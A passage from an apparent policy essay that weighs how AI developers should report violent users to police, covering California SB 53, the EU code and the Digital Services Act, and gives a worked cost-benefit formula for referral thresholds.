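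The Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and injured 27, would not qualify as a reportable incident because the model did none of the listed things. Most of the misuse that developers find among API customers, including the dating-app network and nearly all fraud, would not qualify either. The customers most likely to cause a reportable incident are the few who seek weapons or run large automated attacks.

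Under the EU code, a single death can be enough to require a report if the developer has reason to think its model contributed. Signatories must also monitor their models after release and give users and downstream companies a way to report incidents. The code is therefore more likely than SB 53 to cover harm caused by one customer. A customer whose fine-tuning makes it a provider may have to report on its own version. It is less clear how strong the link between the model and the death has to be, or what the rules require when the death happens outside the EU.

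All these deadlines start after an incident, or after the developer learns of it. None of them would have required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025, when nobody had yet been hurt. SB 53's 24-hour rule resembles a duty to warn but applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. Europe's Digital Services Act comes closer to such a duty, because it requires hosting services to tell the police promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, including one that is likely to take place. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service, and the case for treating an API as one is weaker.

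SB 53 helps some staff who disagree with their managers. It requires large developers to give employees who deal with catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to pass those reports to directors at least every quarter. But this protection probably wouldn't cover an investigator worried about one violent user, for the same reason that the reporting rules don't cover the attack.

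OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of both California and the EU. The company's staff decide at the end of an investigation whether a law applies, and then prepare the report. This could make a 24-hour or two-day deadline hard to meet, since investigating one customer may take longer. Developers would do better to consider whether a law applies when they first set the severity, and to send a short report that they can correct later.

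### Calling the police too often or too late

If developers responded to Tumbler Ridge by reporting every violent conversation, most of the people they reported would be novelists, gamers, angry teenagers or people frightened by their own thoughts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence against people, and that ten of the account owners will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the developer refers 100 accounts to the police, including those of four of the ten. Under a looser rule, it refers 2,000, including those of eight. With the looser rule, the developer refers four more attackers, but also 1,896 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 474 for each extra attacker.

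Whether that is worth doing depends on how much good and harm a referral does. It is worth making if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the person will attack, q is the chance that a referral prevents the attack, H is the harm of an attack and C is the harm of sending the police to an innocent person. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a referral prevents one attack in ten, a referral is justified when p is above about 1 per cent. Under the strict rule, 4 per cent of the people referred are attackers, which is well above that threshold, but only about 0.2 per cent of the extra people referred under the looser rule are attackers, so referring them isn't justified.

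Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the formula shows how much depends on what the police do. If they send a trained officer for a quiet conversation that does a fifth as much harm as the usual visit, the break-even point falls to about 0.2 per cent and the extra referrals become just about worthwhile. If they break down the door with guns drawn, even the strict rule may do more harm than good. A developer that operates worldwide therefore can't sensibly use one threshold everywhere. In some countries the police are a danger to the person reported, particularly if that person is a dissident or is gay.

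Referrals also affect people whom no one reports. Eamonn Maguire of the privacy company Proton told TechRadar that the Florida woman "reportedly used it like a diary, unaware staff could read it". If people learn that a chatbot company may call the police, some who are having violent or suicidal thoughts will stop talking about them, and others will move to a downloadable model that nobody monitors. This worry is reasonable, though Maguire's company gains from it because it sells a more private chatbot.

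Someone could also deliberately trigger a referral to harm another person. A person with access to a classmate's unlocked laptop could type threats to get the classmate reported to the police. On the API, anyone who controlled the customer's software could send threats under any user's identifier. A developer should therefore tell the police how it linked the messages to the person and how sure it is of that link.

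These are good reasons for careful referrals, but they don't justify the rule OpenAI used in June 2025. By then the automated system and the reviewers had narrowed an enormous number of users to one account that, according to press accounts, worried several trained staff. The person behind such an account is far more likely to be dangerous than someone who only set off a classifier. At that stage, a missed warning is likely to do more harm than a mistaken visit. Mother Jones also reports that in the violence cases it documented, specialists in preventing attacks were alarmed by how chatbots can feed a troubled person's plans, which makes waiting for more evidence riskier.

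A developer has options short of calling the police. It can direct the user to a crisis line or, as OpenAI has promised to do, to local services. An API customer that runs a school app, such as Pennyfield, has better options because it can tell the school's safeguarding lead, who may know the pupil and can talk to him the next morning. If he has threatened a teacher and named Friday as the day, telling the safeguarding lead isn't enough, and someone should also call the police on Tuesday night.

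O'Leary also promised to keep working on transparency about OpenAI's reports to law enforcement. Useful figures would include the number of accounts that reviewers considered for referral, the number they referred in each country, and how often the police found a real danger. The police would have to supply the last figure, and they may be reluctant to. Without it, a developer will rarely learn that it referred a harmless user, such as a novelist, although it can learn from the news that it acted too slowly.
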